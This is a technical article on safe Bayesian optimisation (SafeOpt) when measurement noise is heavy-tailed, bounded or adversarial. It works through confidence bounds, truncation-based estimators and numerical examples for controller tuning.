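# Safe exploration when measurement noise is heavy-tailed, bounded or adversarial

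## How noisy measurements become a safe set, and what the noise assumption does

Safe exploration is the task of learning about an unknown system by trying settings on it, without ever trying one that breaks a safety limit. It arises wherever trials take place on the real system, for instance when engineers tune a robot's controller or physicians adjust the electrical stimulation of a patient's spinal cord. The experimenter starts with a few settings known to be safe, usually poor ones, and looks for better ones. Each trial returns a noisy measurement, so every decision to treat a new setting as safe rests on measurements that may be wrong, and a guarantee of safety depends on how wrong they can be.

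Most proofs in the field assume sub-Gaussian noise, meaning zero-mean noise whose large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) list settings where this assumption fails: network delays, radar and LiDAR measurements, and tuning on physical systems where the spread of the noise depends on the parameters under test. How much the failure matters depends on where a proof uses the assumption.

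### A controller tuned in flight

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the position controller of a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller has two parameters, which set how hard the vehicle corrects a position error and how strongly it damps its own velocity. In each trial the quadrotor had to move one metre, and they scored five seconds of flight by a weighted sum of tracking error and control effort. They started with both parameters at −0.4, which made the quadrotor fly badly but stably. They let each parameter range from −0.6 to 0.1, deliberately including positive values that were certain to crash the vehicle. A controller counted as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than the first one. Over 30 flights the algorithm found a fast, smooth controller and tried no unsafe setting.

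Most of the noise in this experiment came from the vehicle's starting position, which was never exactly the same twice, so the same controller scored differently on different flights. The overhead camera system measured positions accurately. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to 10% of the initial controller's performance, which is a judgement about the size of the errors. They also made a judgement about the errors' shape by assuming a Gaussian distribution, and this receives much less attention.

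Such experiments are now common. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned parameters on control and robotics hardware with Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that fit a probabilistic model to the trials so far and use it to choose the next one. The review dates the arrival of safe Bayesian optimisation in robotics to 2016.

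### The SafeOpt algorithm

The quadrotor algorithm extends SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt explores an unknown function f on a finite set of settings. At step t it picks a setting x_t and receives a reading y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t, where ε_t is the noise. Safety means f(x_t) ≥ h at every step, for a threshold h that the user fixes. In the original version, f is also the quantity to maximise. Berkenkamp and colleagues separate the objective from the safety function and allow several safety functions.

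SafeOpt needs a starting safe set S_0, because without one it could not make even a first measurement. It also needs, for each setting x, an interval from a lower bound l_t(x) to an upper bound u_t(x) that contains f(x). A new setting x′ enters the safe set S_t when some x already in S_{t−1} satisfies

l_t(x) − D(x, x′) ≥ h,

where D(x, x′) is the most by which f can drop between x and x′. The reasoning takes one line: f(x) is at least l_t(x), and f(x′) is at least f(x) − D(x, x′), so f(x′) is at least h. Sui and colleagues take D to be a known limit on the slope of f (a Lipschitz constant) times the distance between the settings.

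A setting x′ can also enter the safe set through its own lower bound, if l_t(x′) ≥ h. Berkenkamp and colleagues used only this test on the quadrotor because it needs no Lipschitz constant. That constant is hard to specify in practice, since too small a value lets in unsafe settings and too large a value stalls the search.

SafeOpt considers two kinds of candidate within the safe set. Potential maximisers are settings whose upper bound is at least the highest lower bound in the set. Potential expanders are settings that would add at least one new setting to the safe set if f there equalled its upper bound. The algorithm measures the candidate with the widest interval, updates the intervals and repeats. Sui and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of measurements this procedure needs to find a near-best reachable setting.

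The original SafeOpt intersects each new interval with all earlier intervals for the same setting. Lower bounds therefore never fall and the safe set never shrinks, so a setting that enters by mistake stays in. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead recompute the intervals from scratch at each step, so later readings can remove a setting, though perhaps only after the robot has flown with it.

These steps are all deterministic. The only probabilistic claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain f at every setting and every step simultaneously. When they do, no unsafe trial happens. The failure probability δ comes from the noise alone, since f is unknown but fixed.

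### From readings to an interval

Inferring anything about f at an untried setting requires an assumption about how the values of f at different settings are related. The algorithm uses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that assigns each pair of settings a number for their similarity. The matrix of these numbers for any finite set of settings must have no negative eigenvalues. The squared exponential kernel, for example, equals 1 when the two settings are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

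Each kernel has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. It consists of weighted sums f = Σ α_i k(·, x_i) and their limits, and the squared norm of such a sum is Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j). With the usual kernels a function that rises and falls sharply has a large norm, and a gentle one has a small norm. The standard assumption is that the norm of f is at most a known number B. The same assumption yields a value for the largest possible drop, which Tokmak and colleagues use in place of a Lipschitz constant:

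D(x, x′) = B · √(k(x,x) − 2k(x,x′) + k(x′,x′)).

In practice, B is hard to obtain. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) treats this difficulty as the main obstacle to using these methods and proposes LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety does not depend on B.

SafeOpt then fits a Gaussian process, a probability model under which the values of f at any group of settings have a joint normal distribution with covariances k(x, x′). Write K_t for the matrix of kernel values among the t settings measured so far, k_t(x) for the vector of kernel values between those settings and x, and y for the vector of readings. The model's mean and variance at x are

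μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_t²(x) = k(x,x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

The regularisation λ acts as a noise variance. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, stress that the Gaussian model only helps design the algorithm. Their guarantee doesn't require f or the noise to be Gaussian.

The readings y appear in the mean but not in the variance, so σ_t(x) depends on where the measurements were taken and not on their values. An extreme reading shifts the centre of the interval without changing its width.

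The interval itself is μ_t(x) ± β_t σ_t(x). All the difficulty lies in the confidence multiplier β_t, which has to be large enough for the interval to hold everywhere and always. For noise that is sub-Gaussian with scale R, a valid choice is

β_t = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) − 2 ln δ ).

Fiedler and colleagues derive a bound of this kind from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis and recommend it for SafeOpt because a computer can evaluate it directly from the data. Half the logarithm of the determinant is the information that the measurements give about f under the Gaussian model, and the largest value possible with t settings is the information gain γ_t. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ_t grows only like (ln t)^(d+1), so β_t grows slowly, while σ_t shrinks where the algorithm keeps measuring.

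Earlier multipliers were much larger. The one in the original SafeOpt proof amounts to √(2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)), which comes to over 250 after a single reading in the worked example below, where the computable formula gives 4.7. A multiplier of 250 is too large to explore with, so implementers substituted constants such as 2, 3 or 4, which lose the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues tested the constant 2 on a function of known norm with normally distributed noise, and 2,862 of 10,000 SafeOpt runs tried at least one unsafe setting. The quadrotor flights also used 2, so their lack of safety violations is evidence about that quadrotor and does not test the theorem. An improvised multiplier may also cause safety violations under heavy-tailed noise, so experiments need to separate its effect from that of the noise.

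### Two sources of error

Since the mean is linear in the readings, it can be written μ_t(x) = Σ w_i y_i, with weights w = (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x). Substituting y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i gives

f(x) − μ_t(x) = [ f(x) − Σ w_i f(x_i) ] − Σ w_i ε_i.

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, build their analysis on this split. The bracket is the error that would remain if every reading were exact. It is there because f is unexplored at x, and because the regression smooths. The norm bound controls it. In the RKHS the value f(x) is the inner product of f with k(·, x), so the bracket is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − Σ w_i k(·, x_i), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by B times the norm of that difference. Multiplying out the norm gives

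| f(x) − Σ w_i f(x_i) | ≤ B · √( σ_t²(x) − λ Σ w_i² ) ≤ B σ_t(x).

No property of the noise enters this line. For given settings it holds with certainty, whether the readings are perfect, heavy-tailed or forged.

The noise acts directly only through the second part, Σ w_i ε_i, a weighted sum of the individual errors. The usual proof bounds it for all x at once by another application of Cauchy–Schwarz:

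| Σ w_i ε_i | ≤ (σ_t(x)/√λ) · N_t, where N_t² = εᵀ K_t (K_t + λI)⁻¹ ε.

N_t is a single number for the whole run up to step t and is the same for every setting. The proof has to show that N_t stays below R · √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) − 2 ln δ). Adding the two parts gives the multiplier β_t. Every alternative treatment of noise has to either replace this bound on N_t or bound the weighted sum in some other way.

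### What the proof takes from the noise

The formal condition is that, for every real number s,

E[ exp(s ε_t) | past ] ≤ exp(s² R²/2),

where "past" includes all earlier settings and errors and also the setting x_t just chosen. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a short proof of the bound on N_t from this condition. They consider the quantity

M_t = det(I + K_t/λ)^(−1/2) · exp( N_t² / (2R²) ),

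which starts at 1, and show that it is a supermartingale: given the past, its expected next value is no larger than its present value. A result known as Ville's inequality then applies. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ the quantity M_t stays below 1/δ forever, and taking logarithms turns that statement into the required limit on N_t. The word "ever" does a lot of work here. It makes the guarantee hold over the whole run, however long the run lasts and whenever the experimenter decides to stop.

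The condition packs three separate facts about the noise into one inequality.

Light tails keep E[exp(s ε)] finite. Under Student's t distribution, a standard model for data with occasional large errors, it is infinite for every s other than zero. The condition fails for every R, so the proof does not apply even if R is raised to allow for outliers.

The noise must also have mean zero. For small s the left side of the condition is about 1 + s·E[ε_t | past] and the right side is 1 plus a term of order s², so the inequality can hold for both signs of s only if the mean is zero. A mean of zero lets errors cancel as readings accumulate. Without it the interval closes in on the wrong value. Suppose R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, B = 1, δ = 0.01 and k(x,x) = 1, and readings at one setting are 0.05 too high on average. After about 115 readings at that setting, the half-width β_t σ_t(x) is just under 0.05 and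 the interval is centred 0.05 above the true value. The interval therefore no longer contains the true value, and more readings narrow it further. A quadrotor that always started slightly to the same side of its mark could produce this kind of error, and the spread of its scores would not reveal it.

Both properties have to hold conditionally on the past, because SafeOpt chooses its settings from earlier readings. A high reading at x may lead the algorithm to measure near x next, so the weights w_i depend on earlier errors, and Σ w_i ε_i is no longer a sum with fixed coefficients. The conditional form therefore requires the next error to be centred and light-tailed whatever has happened so far and whichever setting comes next. Chowdhury and Gopalan allow the noise sequence to be otherwise arbitrary, so errors need not be independent or share one distribution. An experimenter who quietly repeats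 disappointing trials breaks the condition even with a perfect sensor. A disturbance that carries over from one trial to the next also breaks it. Teutsch and colleagues treat the settings as fixed in advance, which suits regression on an existing data set, but their bounds need further justification before they apply to an algorithm that picks settings as it goes.

### A ladder of noise classes

Each class of noise in the table contains the one above it, provided that all the noise has mean zero. Teutsch and colleagues set out the first four classes, and work on heavy-tailed optimisation adds the fifth.

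| Class | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with bound E | The error never exceeds E in absolute value | Uniform error between −E and E |
| Sub-Gaussian, with scale R | E[exp(sε)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for all s | Thermal noise in a resistor |
| Sub-exponential | The same kind of inequality, but only for s close enough to zero | Chi-squared noise with its mean subtracted; some models of wind-power forecast errors |
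| Finite variance | E[ε²] is finite | Log-normal noise with its mean subtracted; Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom |
| Finite moment of order 1+α | The average of the absolute error raised to the power 1+α is finite, for some α between 0 and 1 | Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom, for any α below 1 |

Weaker noise assumptions give much looser bounds on the chance of a large error. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R, the probability of an error of 20R or more is below 10⁻⁸⁶. If only the variance is known to be R², the best general bound is Chebyshev's inequality, which gives at most 1 in 400. Large errors may be far less likely under particular finite-variance distributions, but a guarantee for the whole class has to cover the worst of them.

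Under sub-exponential noise, exponential averages are still finite for a limited range of s, and supermartingale arguments still work in modified form. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends the analysis to sub-exponential noise and derives performance bounds for optimisation without safety limits. Under the next weaker assumption, the exponential average may be infinite, and a proof has to alter the data or the estimator before it can use one.

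Noise bounded by E is sub-Gaussian with scale E only if its mean is zero. The original SafeOpt proof by Sui and colleagues assumed bounded noise with mean zero given the history, and the sub-Gaussian version came later. A sensor that always reads 0.05 too high also has bounded noise, but the sub-Gaussian interval fails for it in the way just described. Noise that is bounded but otherwise arbitrary therefore needs a guarantee that doesn't rely on errors cancelling.

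Adversarial noise does not fit on a scale of tail conditions. An adversary who sees the chosen setting before falsifying the reading can push every error in the same direction, so the conditional mean of the error is not zero, and the errors may not follow any probability distribution. A budget, which limits the total amount of falsification over the run, replaces the tail condition.

### One bad reading

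A small calculation shows the effect of a single outlier. The setting x is in the starting safe set, and x′ is outside it. They are close neighbours, with k(x,x) = k(x′,x′) = 1 and k(x,x′) = 0.9. As before, λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, and the threshold h is now 0. The true values are f(x) = 0.2, which is safe, and f(x′) = −0.1, which is not. These values are compatible with the norm bound because a function that takes both can have a norm as small as about 0.67.

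The algorithm makes one measurement, at x, and reads y. With a single reading K_t is just the number 1, and the multiplier is

β_1 = 1 + √( ln 101 − 2 ln 0.01 ) = 1 + √13.83 ≈ 4.72.

At x′ the model's mean is (0.9/1.01)·y ≈ 0.891y and its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.81/1.01) ≈ 0.445. The lower bound at x′ is therefore about 0.891y − 2.10, which reaches zero when y is about 2.36. Any higher reading certifies x′ as safe using the lower bound at x′ itself, which is the test Berkenkamp and colleagues use.

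The true value at x is 0.2, so a reading of 2.36 contains an error of about 2.16, or 21.6 R. Under normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, the probability of an error this large is below 10⁻¹⁰². Under Student's t noise with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 0.1, it is roughly 1 in 9,000. The t distribution's larger standard deviation, about 0.17 at that scale, explains little of the gap. Shrinking the t noise to a standard deviation of 0.1 still leaves a probability of about 1 in 47,000.

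Most of the error at x′ comes from noise. The part due to unexplored f puts the estimate 0.1 + 0.891 × 0.2, or about 0.28, above the truth, well inside the 0.44 that the norm bound allows for it. The weighted noise adds 0.891 × 2.16, or about 1.92. The estimate is therefore about 2.20 above the truth, while the interval allowed for only 2.10.

A bad reading can more easily make SafeOpt's drop rule fail here. The rule uses the lower bound at x, where the algorithm has just measured and the standard deviation is only about 0.10. That lower bound is roughly 0.990y − 0.47, and the largest possible drop from x to x′ is √0.2 ≈ 0.45, so a reading of about 0.93 is enough to admit x′. Such a reading requires an error of 7.3 R, which normal noise produces about twice in ten trillion readings and the t noise about once in 370.

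These probabilities concern one unlucky pair of settings, but the proof's 1% failure probability for the whole run does not cover the t noise in general. The proof's allowance for N_t should fail in at most 1% of entire runs. With the t distribution above, it fails on 3.3% of first readings alone, compared with about 0.02% for normal noise. Not every such failure leads to an unsafe trial, because the allowance for unexplored f often has slack, but the stated δ no longer bounds the probability that the allowance for N_t fails.

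An outlier does the most harm early. Suppose the algorithm has taken nine accurate readings of 0.2 at x before the bad one. The drop rule then admits x′ only if the tenth reading is wrong by about 41 R, because each reading now carries roughly a tenth of the weight. Under the t noise, the chance of an error that large is about 1 in 61,000. Repeated measurement therefore helps, but SafeOpt doesn't require it. It admits a setting as soon as the inequality holds, and in its original form it never removes it afterwards.

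A false high reading at x raises the lower bounds there and at similar settings, which can let an unsafe setting into the safe set. A false low reading doesn't create this danger, but it slows exploration and may limit how far it reaches. It lowers the same bounds, so the algorithm needs more measurements before it admits settings that are in fact safe. With intersected intervals, it may also permanently lower an upper bound and remove a useful expander from consideration.

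This asymmetry holds for one reading but can fail for several, because the weights w_i can be negative. Suppose three settings lie in a row under a squared exponential kernel, with similarity 0.9 between neighbours, and only the first two are measured. The weights for the third setting are about −0.70 and 1.52, because the model extrapolates the trend from the first to the second. A reading at the first setting that is too low by 1 makes the trend look steeper and raises the estimate at the third by 0.70. A filter that removes only suspiciously high readings therefore does not protect the safe set, since errors in either direction can cause an unsafe setting to be certified as safe.

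## Heavy-tailed noise: discarding extreme measurements

If an algorithm limits the size of the readings before using them, the exponential average in the usual proof becomes finite again. Limiting them also introduces a systematic error, because some extreme readings carry real information about f. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, worked out this trade-off for kernel regression. Their method searches for good settings without a safety limit, so showing what it offers safe exploration takes a separate argument.

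### Truncating each reading

Their noise assumption is a moment condition on the reading y_t:

E[ |y_t|^(1+α) | past ] ≤ v,

where the user knows both v and the exponent α, which is above 0 and at most 1. With α = 1 the condition bounds the mean square of the reading. Smaller values of α allow noise with infinite variance.

Their first algorithm modifies GP-UCB, a standard method that always measures the setting with the highest upper bound. At step t the modified version compares the reading with a truncation level

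b_t = v^(1/(1+α)) · t^(1/(2(1+α)))

and replaces the reading by zero if its absolute value exceeds b_t. It then computes the model's mean from the truncated readings. The standard deviation σ_t stays as it was. The confidence multiplier becomes

β_t = B + (3 b_t/√λ) · √L_t, where L_t = ln det(I + K_t/λ) − 2 ln δ.

This is the sub-Gaussian multiplier with 3b_t in place of R.

The proof splits the error of a truncated reading into a bias, which is the average amount that truncation removes, and a random remainder with mean zero. Whenever |y| exceeds b, |y| is smaller than |y|^(1+α)/b^α, so the bias at step t is at most v/b_t^α. The remainder never exceeds 2b_t, so it is sub-Gaussian with scale 2b_t and the usual sub-Gaussian argument applies. Over the whole run, the remainder contributes at most 2b_t√L_t to the noise term N_t, and the biases contribute at most √2·b_t. Their sum is below 3b_t√L_t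 for any reasonable δ.

The truncation level has to rise over time because a fixed level would leave a permanent bias. With α = 1 and a constant level b, the average of many readings at one setting could settle as far as v/b from the true value while the interval around it kept shrinking. If the level rose as fast as √t, however, the multiplier would grow as fast as σ_t falls at a repeatedly measured setting, and the interval would never narrow. The chosen exponent balances these two effects. For α = 1, the level rises from about 3.2√v at t = 100 to 10√v at t = 10,000, and the largest possible bias falls from about 0.32√v to 0.1√v. The interval at a repeatedly measured setting then narrows roughly as t^(−1/4), compared with t^(−1/2) under sub-Gaussian noise.

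### Truncating weighted readings

This first method is wasteful because it treats every reading as if it could vary by the full b_t, although most are far smaller. It also ignores each reading's weight in the estimate. Work on linear bandits, where f is a linear function of a few known features, had already dealt with both problems. *Nearly Optimal Regret for Stochastic Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two steps in that work. Medina and Yang (2016) truncated raw readings at a level with the same exponent as b_t. *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2018) then truncated the product of each reading and its weight.

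Chowdhury and Gopalan applied the second idea to kernels in their ATA-GP-UCB algorithm. A kernel usually corresponds to infinitely many features, so they first approximate it with m features, choosing a map φ from settings to m-dimensional vectors such that k(x, x′) ≈ φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). They use either quadrature Fourier features, which are sines and cosines fixed in advance by a numerical integration rule, or the Nyström method, which builds features from a random sample of the settings measured so far, favouring those where the model is uncertain.

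In this m-dimensional space the regression estimate depends on m weighted sums of the readings, one for each direction. For direction i the sum is Σ u_{i,s} y_s, with weights u_{i,s} that depend on the measured settings. The algorithm drops every product u_{i,s} y_s that exceeds a new level,

b_t = (v/ln(2mT/δ))^(1/(1+α)) · t^((1−α)/(2(1+α))),

where T is the planned number of measurements. It applies this test to all past readings at every step, because the weights keep changing.

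The squared weights in each direction sum to at most 1, so a typical weight after t readings is about 1/√t. If α = 1 and the weights are equal, a constant limit on the products amounts to a limit on raw readings that rises as √t. The algorithm therefore loses far fewer readings than before. The random part stays small as well, because the proof now uses Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the variance of the products as well as their maximum size. In each direction the bias is at most v·b_t^(−α) times the sum of |u_{i,s}|^(1+α), and that sum is at most t^((1−α)/2). Balancing this bias against a random error of order b_t gives the multiplier

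β_t = B + 4√(m/λ) · v^(1/(1+α)) · (ln(2mT/δ))^(α/(1+α)) · t^((1−α)/(2(1+α))).

With finite variance the power of t disappears, and the multiplier stays constant throughout the run.

| | Truncating readings | Truncating weighted readings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of β_t, α = 1 | t^(1/4) | none |
| Growth of β_t, α = 1/2 | t^(1/3) | t^(1/6) |
| Regret, α = 1 | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| Regret, α = 1/2 | T^(5/6) | T^(2/3) |

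The table leaves out logarithms and the information gain, and the regret rates are those for the squared exponential kernel.

Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof for the refined method assumes that the noise is independent of the settings measured, which an adaptive algorithm does not ensure. The weights at step t depend on all the settings measured up to then, and the later settings depend on the earlier noise because the algorithm chose them in response to earlier readings. The first method avoids this problem because it truncates each reading once, at a level fixed in advance. Xue and colleagues handle the dependence in the linear case with a master algorithm that sorts the readings into sets within which they are independent.

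### Regret and its lower limit

The last rows of the table give regret, the total shortfall from always using the best setting x*:

R_T = Σ [ f(x*) − f(x_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per trial tends to zero. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove regret of order γ_T·T^((2+α)/(2(1+α))) for the first method and γ_T·T^(1/(1+α)) for the refined one, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee a rate below T^(1/(1+α)) with the squared exponential kernel, so the refined method achieves the best possible power of T for that kernel. When the noise has finite variance (α = 1), this power gives the √T rate known for sub-Gaussian noise.

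The lower bound comes from a distribution in which rare readings carry all the information. Suppose α = 1, v = 1, and f is 0.1 at its peak. A reading at the peak is 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 0.1 and its mean square is 1, as required. Settings with f = 0 always return 0, so about 99 out of 100 readings at the best setting are the same as readings where f = 0. An algorithm that discarded the 10s as outliers would estimate f as 0 everywhere.

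The 2019 regret bound is weak for the rougher Matérn kernels. In two dimensions, with finite variance and smoothness ν = 5/2, it grows faster than T and so guarantees nothing. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) gives a bound that grows more slowly than T for every Matérn kernel and every α. In this example it is about T^0.64. In each phase, the paper's algorithm draws settings at random from a distribution fixed beforehand, estimates f with truncated means and eliminates poor candidates. Because the distribution is fixed first, the settings within a phase do not depend on earlier noise in that phase. But the algorithm samples from all the remaining candidates, so a safe version would have to restrict each phase to the current safe set.

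### The experiments

Chowdhury and Gopalan compared their two methods on synthetic and real data. For the synthetic tests, they ran 20 trials, each with 20,000 measurements of a new random function on 100 points between 0 and 1. One test added Student's t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, which has variance 3. Another drew the readings from a Pareto distribution with shape 2, whose variance is infinite, and used α = 0.9. They repeated the test with Student's t noise using a Matérn kernel.

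Two further tests used recorded data. In one, the algorithm searched 29 stocks for the one with the highest average closing price from January 2016 to April 2019. In the other, it searched for the most brightly lit of 41 light sensors in an office at Carnegie Mellon University. Statistical tests rejected a normal distribution for both data sets. The refined method had lower average regret in every experiment, and the Nyström version did at least as well as the Fourier version in every experiment that included both.

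These results support the ranking of the two methods but provide little evidence on whether the intervals are valid. The experiments used multipliers and truncation levels that match the theory only in order of magnitude. In the synthetic tests, B was the maximum of |f|, which is never larger than the norm that the theorem requires and is usually smaller. The algorithms also received a value of v computed from the true function or from the data. Chowdhury and Gopalan left untruncated GP-UCB out of these tests because no finite R exists. The Pareto test would also be a mild test of safety, because its readings never fall below half of f and its outliers are all high.

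A separate test compared GP-UCB with and without truncation on a function f scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Measurements were exact except at one randomly chosen point, where the error was +10 or −10 with equal probability. After 10,000 measurements with the multiplier ln t, ordinary GP-UCB had a poor estimate of f. With measurements above t^(1/4) set to zero, the estimate was almost accurate, and the interval contained f at every point. These results are averages over 50 repetitions.

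This test is less convincing than it looks. An error of ±10 with mean zero is bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian with R = 10, so a valid interval exists without truncation, though it needs a larger multiplier than ln t. The truncation level t^(1/4) corresponds to v = 1, but the mean square of a reading at the noisy point is at least 100. With a correct v of 101, the level would start at about 10 and rise, and the algorithm would truncate almost nothing. Truncation worked here because the level was far too low and the substitute value, zero, happened to be close to f.

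### Using the truncated interval for safety

Chowdhury and Gopalan prove that the first method's interval contains f at all settings and steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof works for any rule that picks the next setting from past data, including SafeOpt, so SafeOpt could use this interval to get a safety guarantee under heavy-tailed noise. The regret bound would not apply to SafeOpt, because it assumes the algorithm may measure the setting with the highest upper bound even when that setting is outside the safe set. Tokmak and colleagues noted in 2025 that the existing heavy-tailed methods, including the kernel version, did not account for constraints and had not been applied to safe Bayesian optimisation.

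One part of the proof must be fixed before anyone relies on it for safety. It uses an inequality that holds at all steps simultaneously for a single constant R, but Chowdhury and Gopalan apply it with 2b_t, which grows. Using a separate failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²) at each step fixes this, because these probabilities add up to δ, and it adds only a logarithmic term to L_t. Teutsch and colleagues split the probability this way in their truncation bound, which assumes settings fixed in advance.

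The refined interval is harder to transfer. Besides the dependence problem, the Fourier version adds an approximation error of order B·√ε_m·t², where ε_m is the largest error in the approximated kernel. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in this term. The constant doesn't affect the growth rate, but an algorithm needs a numerical value for it to check whether a lower bound exceeds h.

The main problem with the first method is that its interval is too wide. In the earlier example of one bad reading, the Student's t noise has variance 0.03 and |f| may be as large as 1, so v = 1.03. After one reading the multiplier is about 114, compared with 4.7 from the sub-Gaussian formula. The largest reading that survives truncation is about 1.01, and the interval at the neighbouring setting extends about 50 in each direction, so a single outlier can no longer certify that setting, but a correct reading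 cannot certify anything either. Reducing the half-width to 0.2 at one setting takes about 50 million readings, compared with seven in the sub-Gaussian case.

The refined multiplier does not help in a short run. With 32 features and T = 10,000, it starts at about 970, and the first method's multiplier reaches that value only after more than 2,000 readings at one setting. The refined multiplier's slower growth therefore helps in long computer experiments, but 30 flights are too few for it to help in tuning a robot.

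Most of the width in this example comes from f rather than the noise, because the moment condition applies to the whole reading, f(x) plus noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan remark that a moment bound on the noise is enough if the user also has a bound on f. If F is the largest possible |f| and the noise has zero mean and variance s², then v = F² + s². For smaller α, v = 2^α·(F^(1+α) + m) works if m bounds the noise moment of order 1+α. Teutsch and colleagues consider this need for extra knowledge about f a drawback. The norm bound already gives |f(x)| ≤ B·√k(x,x), but this may be loose, and using it makes the noise part of the interval also depend on B being right.

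The condition also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Do and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Visible Tails* that adding a large enough constant to all rewards makes such moments arbitrarily large. If f is about 100 and the noise has standard deviation 1, then √v is about 100. A sensible user would first subtract a baseline prediction from the measurements and then truncate the differences. In the earlier example, a baseline accurate to within 0.1 reduces v to 0.04 and the first multiplier to about 23, provided that B also bounds the norm of the difference between f and the baseline.

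### When a warning becomes a zero

Discarding extreme readings harms safe exploration most when the readings are low, because they may be the only sign that a setting is dangerous. Suppose readings at a setting x are 0.4 with probability 0.99 and −29.6 with probability 0.01. The true value is f(x) = 0.1, and the mean square is about 8.9. If v equals this mean square, the truncation level stays below 29.6 for more than 9,000 steps. Until then, the algorithm replaces every low reading with zero, and the average of the truncated readings is close to 0.4. The estimate is then 0.3 too high, and without the wide interval around it, a drop rule could admit a neighbour where f is −0.2.

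The effect of replacing a reading by zero also depends on the threshold. If h = 0, a discarded reading counts as exactly on the limit, but if h = −5, the algorithm records a catastrophic reading of −50 as five units better than the limit. Clipping extreme readings to b_t or −b_t, whichever is nearer, would preserve some of the warning. The proof still holds without changes, because clipping never alters a reading by more than replacing it with zero does, and the clipped reading still lies between −b_t and b_t. In the example, clipping would lower the average at t = 100 from about 0.40 to 0.30. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, so the algorithm still needs the wider interval.

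### When v and α are unknown

Setting v too high widens the interval but keeps it valid, while setting it too low may invalidate it. Suppose α = 1 and the user's v is too small by a factor c. The bound on the random part still holds, since the truncated readings still lie between −b_t and b_t, but the bound on the bias fails because the bias may now contribute √2·c·b_t to N_t. The constant 3 in the multiplier is large enough to absorb this extra bias for c up to √(L_t/2), which is about 2.6 after one reading in the numerical example. For larger c, the proof no longer guarantees that the interval is valid.

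Estimating v from early data can produce a much larger error. In the example with rare readings of −29.6, a batch of 50 readings has a 61% chance of containing none. The estimated mean square is then 0.16, too small by a factor of about 56. The theoretical multiplier is so large that the interval would still contain the true value for about the first 180,000 readings at that setting. With an improvised multiplier of 2, as in many SafeOpt experiments, the interval would exclude the true value after one reading of 0.4.

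Setting α too low is safe if the user adjusts v to match. A bound v on the mean square implies that the moment of order 1.5 is at most v^0.75. The level for α = 1/2 is then √v·t^(1/3), which at t = 10,000 is 21.5√v instead of the 10√v for α = 1. Setting α too high is dangerous because the corresponding moment may be infinite, in which case no finite v is correct. Genalti and Metelli (2026) stress in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that an error in α changes the rate at which estimates improve, not just the constants.

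They study bandits with a finite number of separate options and show how not knowing the two parameters worsens the achievable regret. Data cannot reveal either parameter reliably, since both describe events that a finite sample may not contain. With finite variance and an unknown v, the best regret guarantee that balances worst-case and favourable problems rises from about √T to T^(2/3). No algorithm can guarantee regret below order T uniformly over all α. Their algorithm tries every option for a scheduled period and then commits to one, which is acceptable because trying a bad option only adds some regret. Safe exploration needs a valid lower bound before it tries a new setting, so it cannot gather the missing information this way.

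An extra assumption about the shape of the distribution can replace knowledge of v and α. Do and Nguyen assume that, for the best option, any set of rewards with small total probability p raises the mean by at most a·√p times a measure of the spread of the remaining rewards. The observed spread then indicates how much unseen rewards could raise the mean. Given the constant a and the largest p that the condition covers, their algorithm adapts to each option's tail without needing its α or v.

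For safety, the condition would have to be reversed so that it applies to hidden low readings, and it would have to hold at every setting the algorithm measures. The example fails this reversed condition for every a, because the rare low readings lower the mean by 0.3 while the other readings all equal 0.4 and so have no spread. The user would also still have to supply a and the range of p from outside knowledge. Do and Nguyen prove that no strategy can achieve their logarithmic regret on all such problems without this information.

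## Heavy-tailed noise: median of means and other robust averages

Unlike truncation, median of means doesn't require choosing a cutoff level based on how large f and the noise can be. The experimenter takes repeated readings of one quantity, splits them into groups, averages each group and uses the median of the averages. An extreme reading distorts its own group's average, but this hardly moves the median as long as most of the other averages are accurate.

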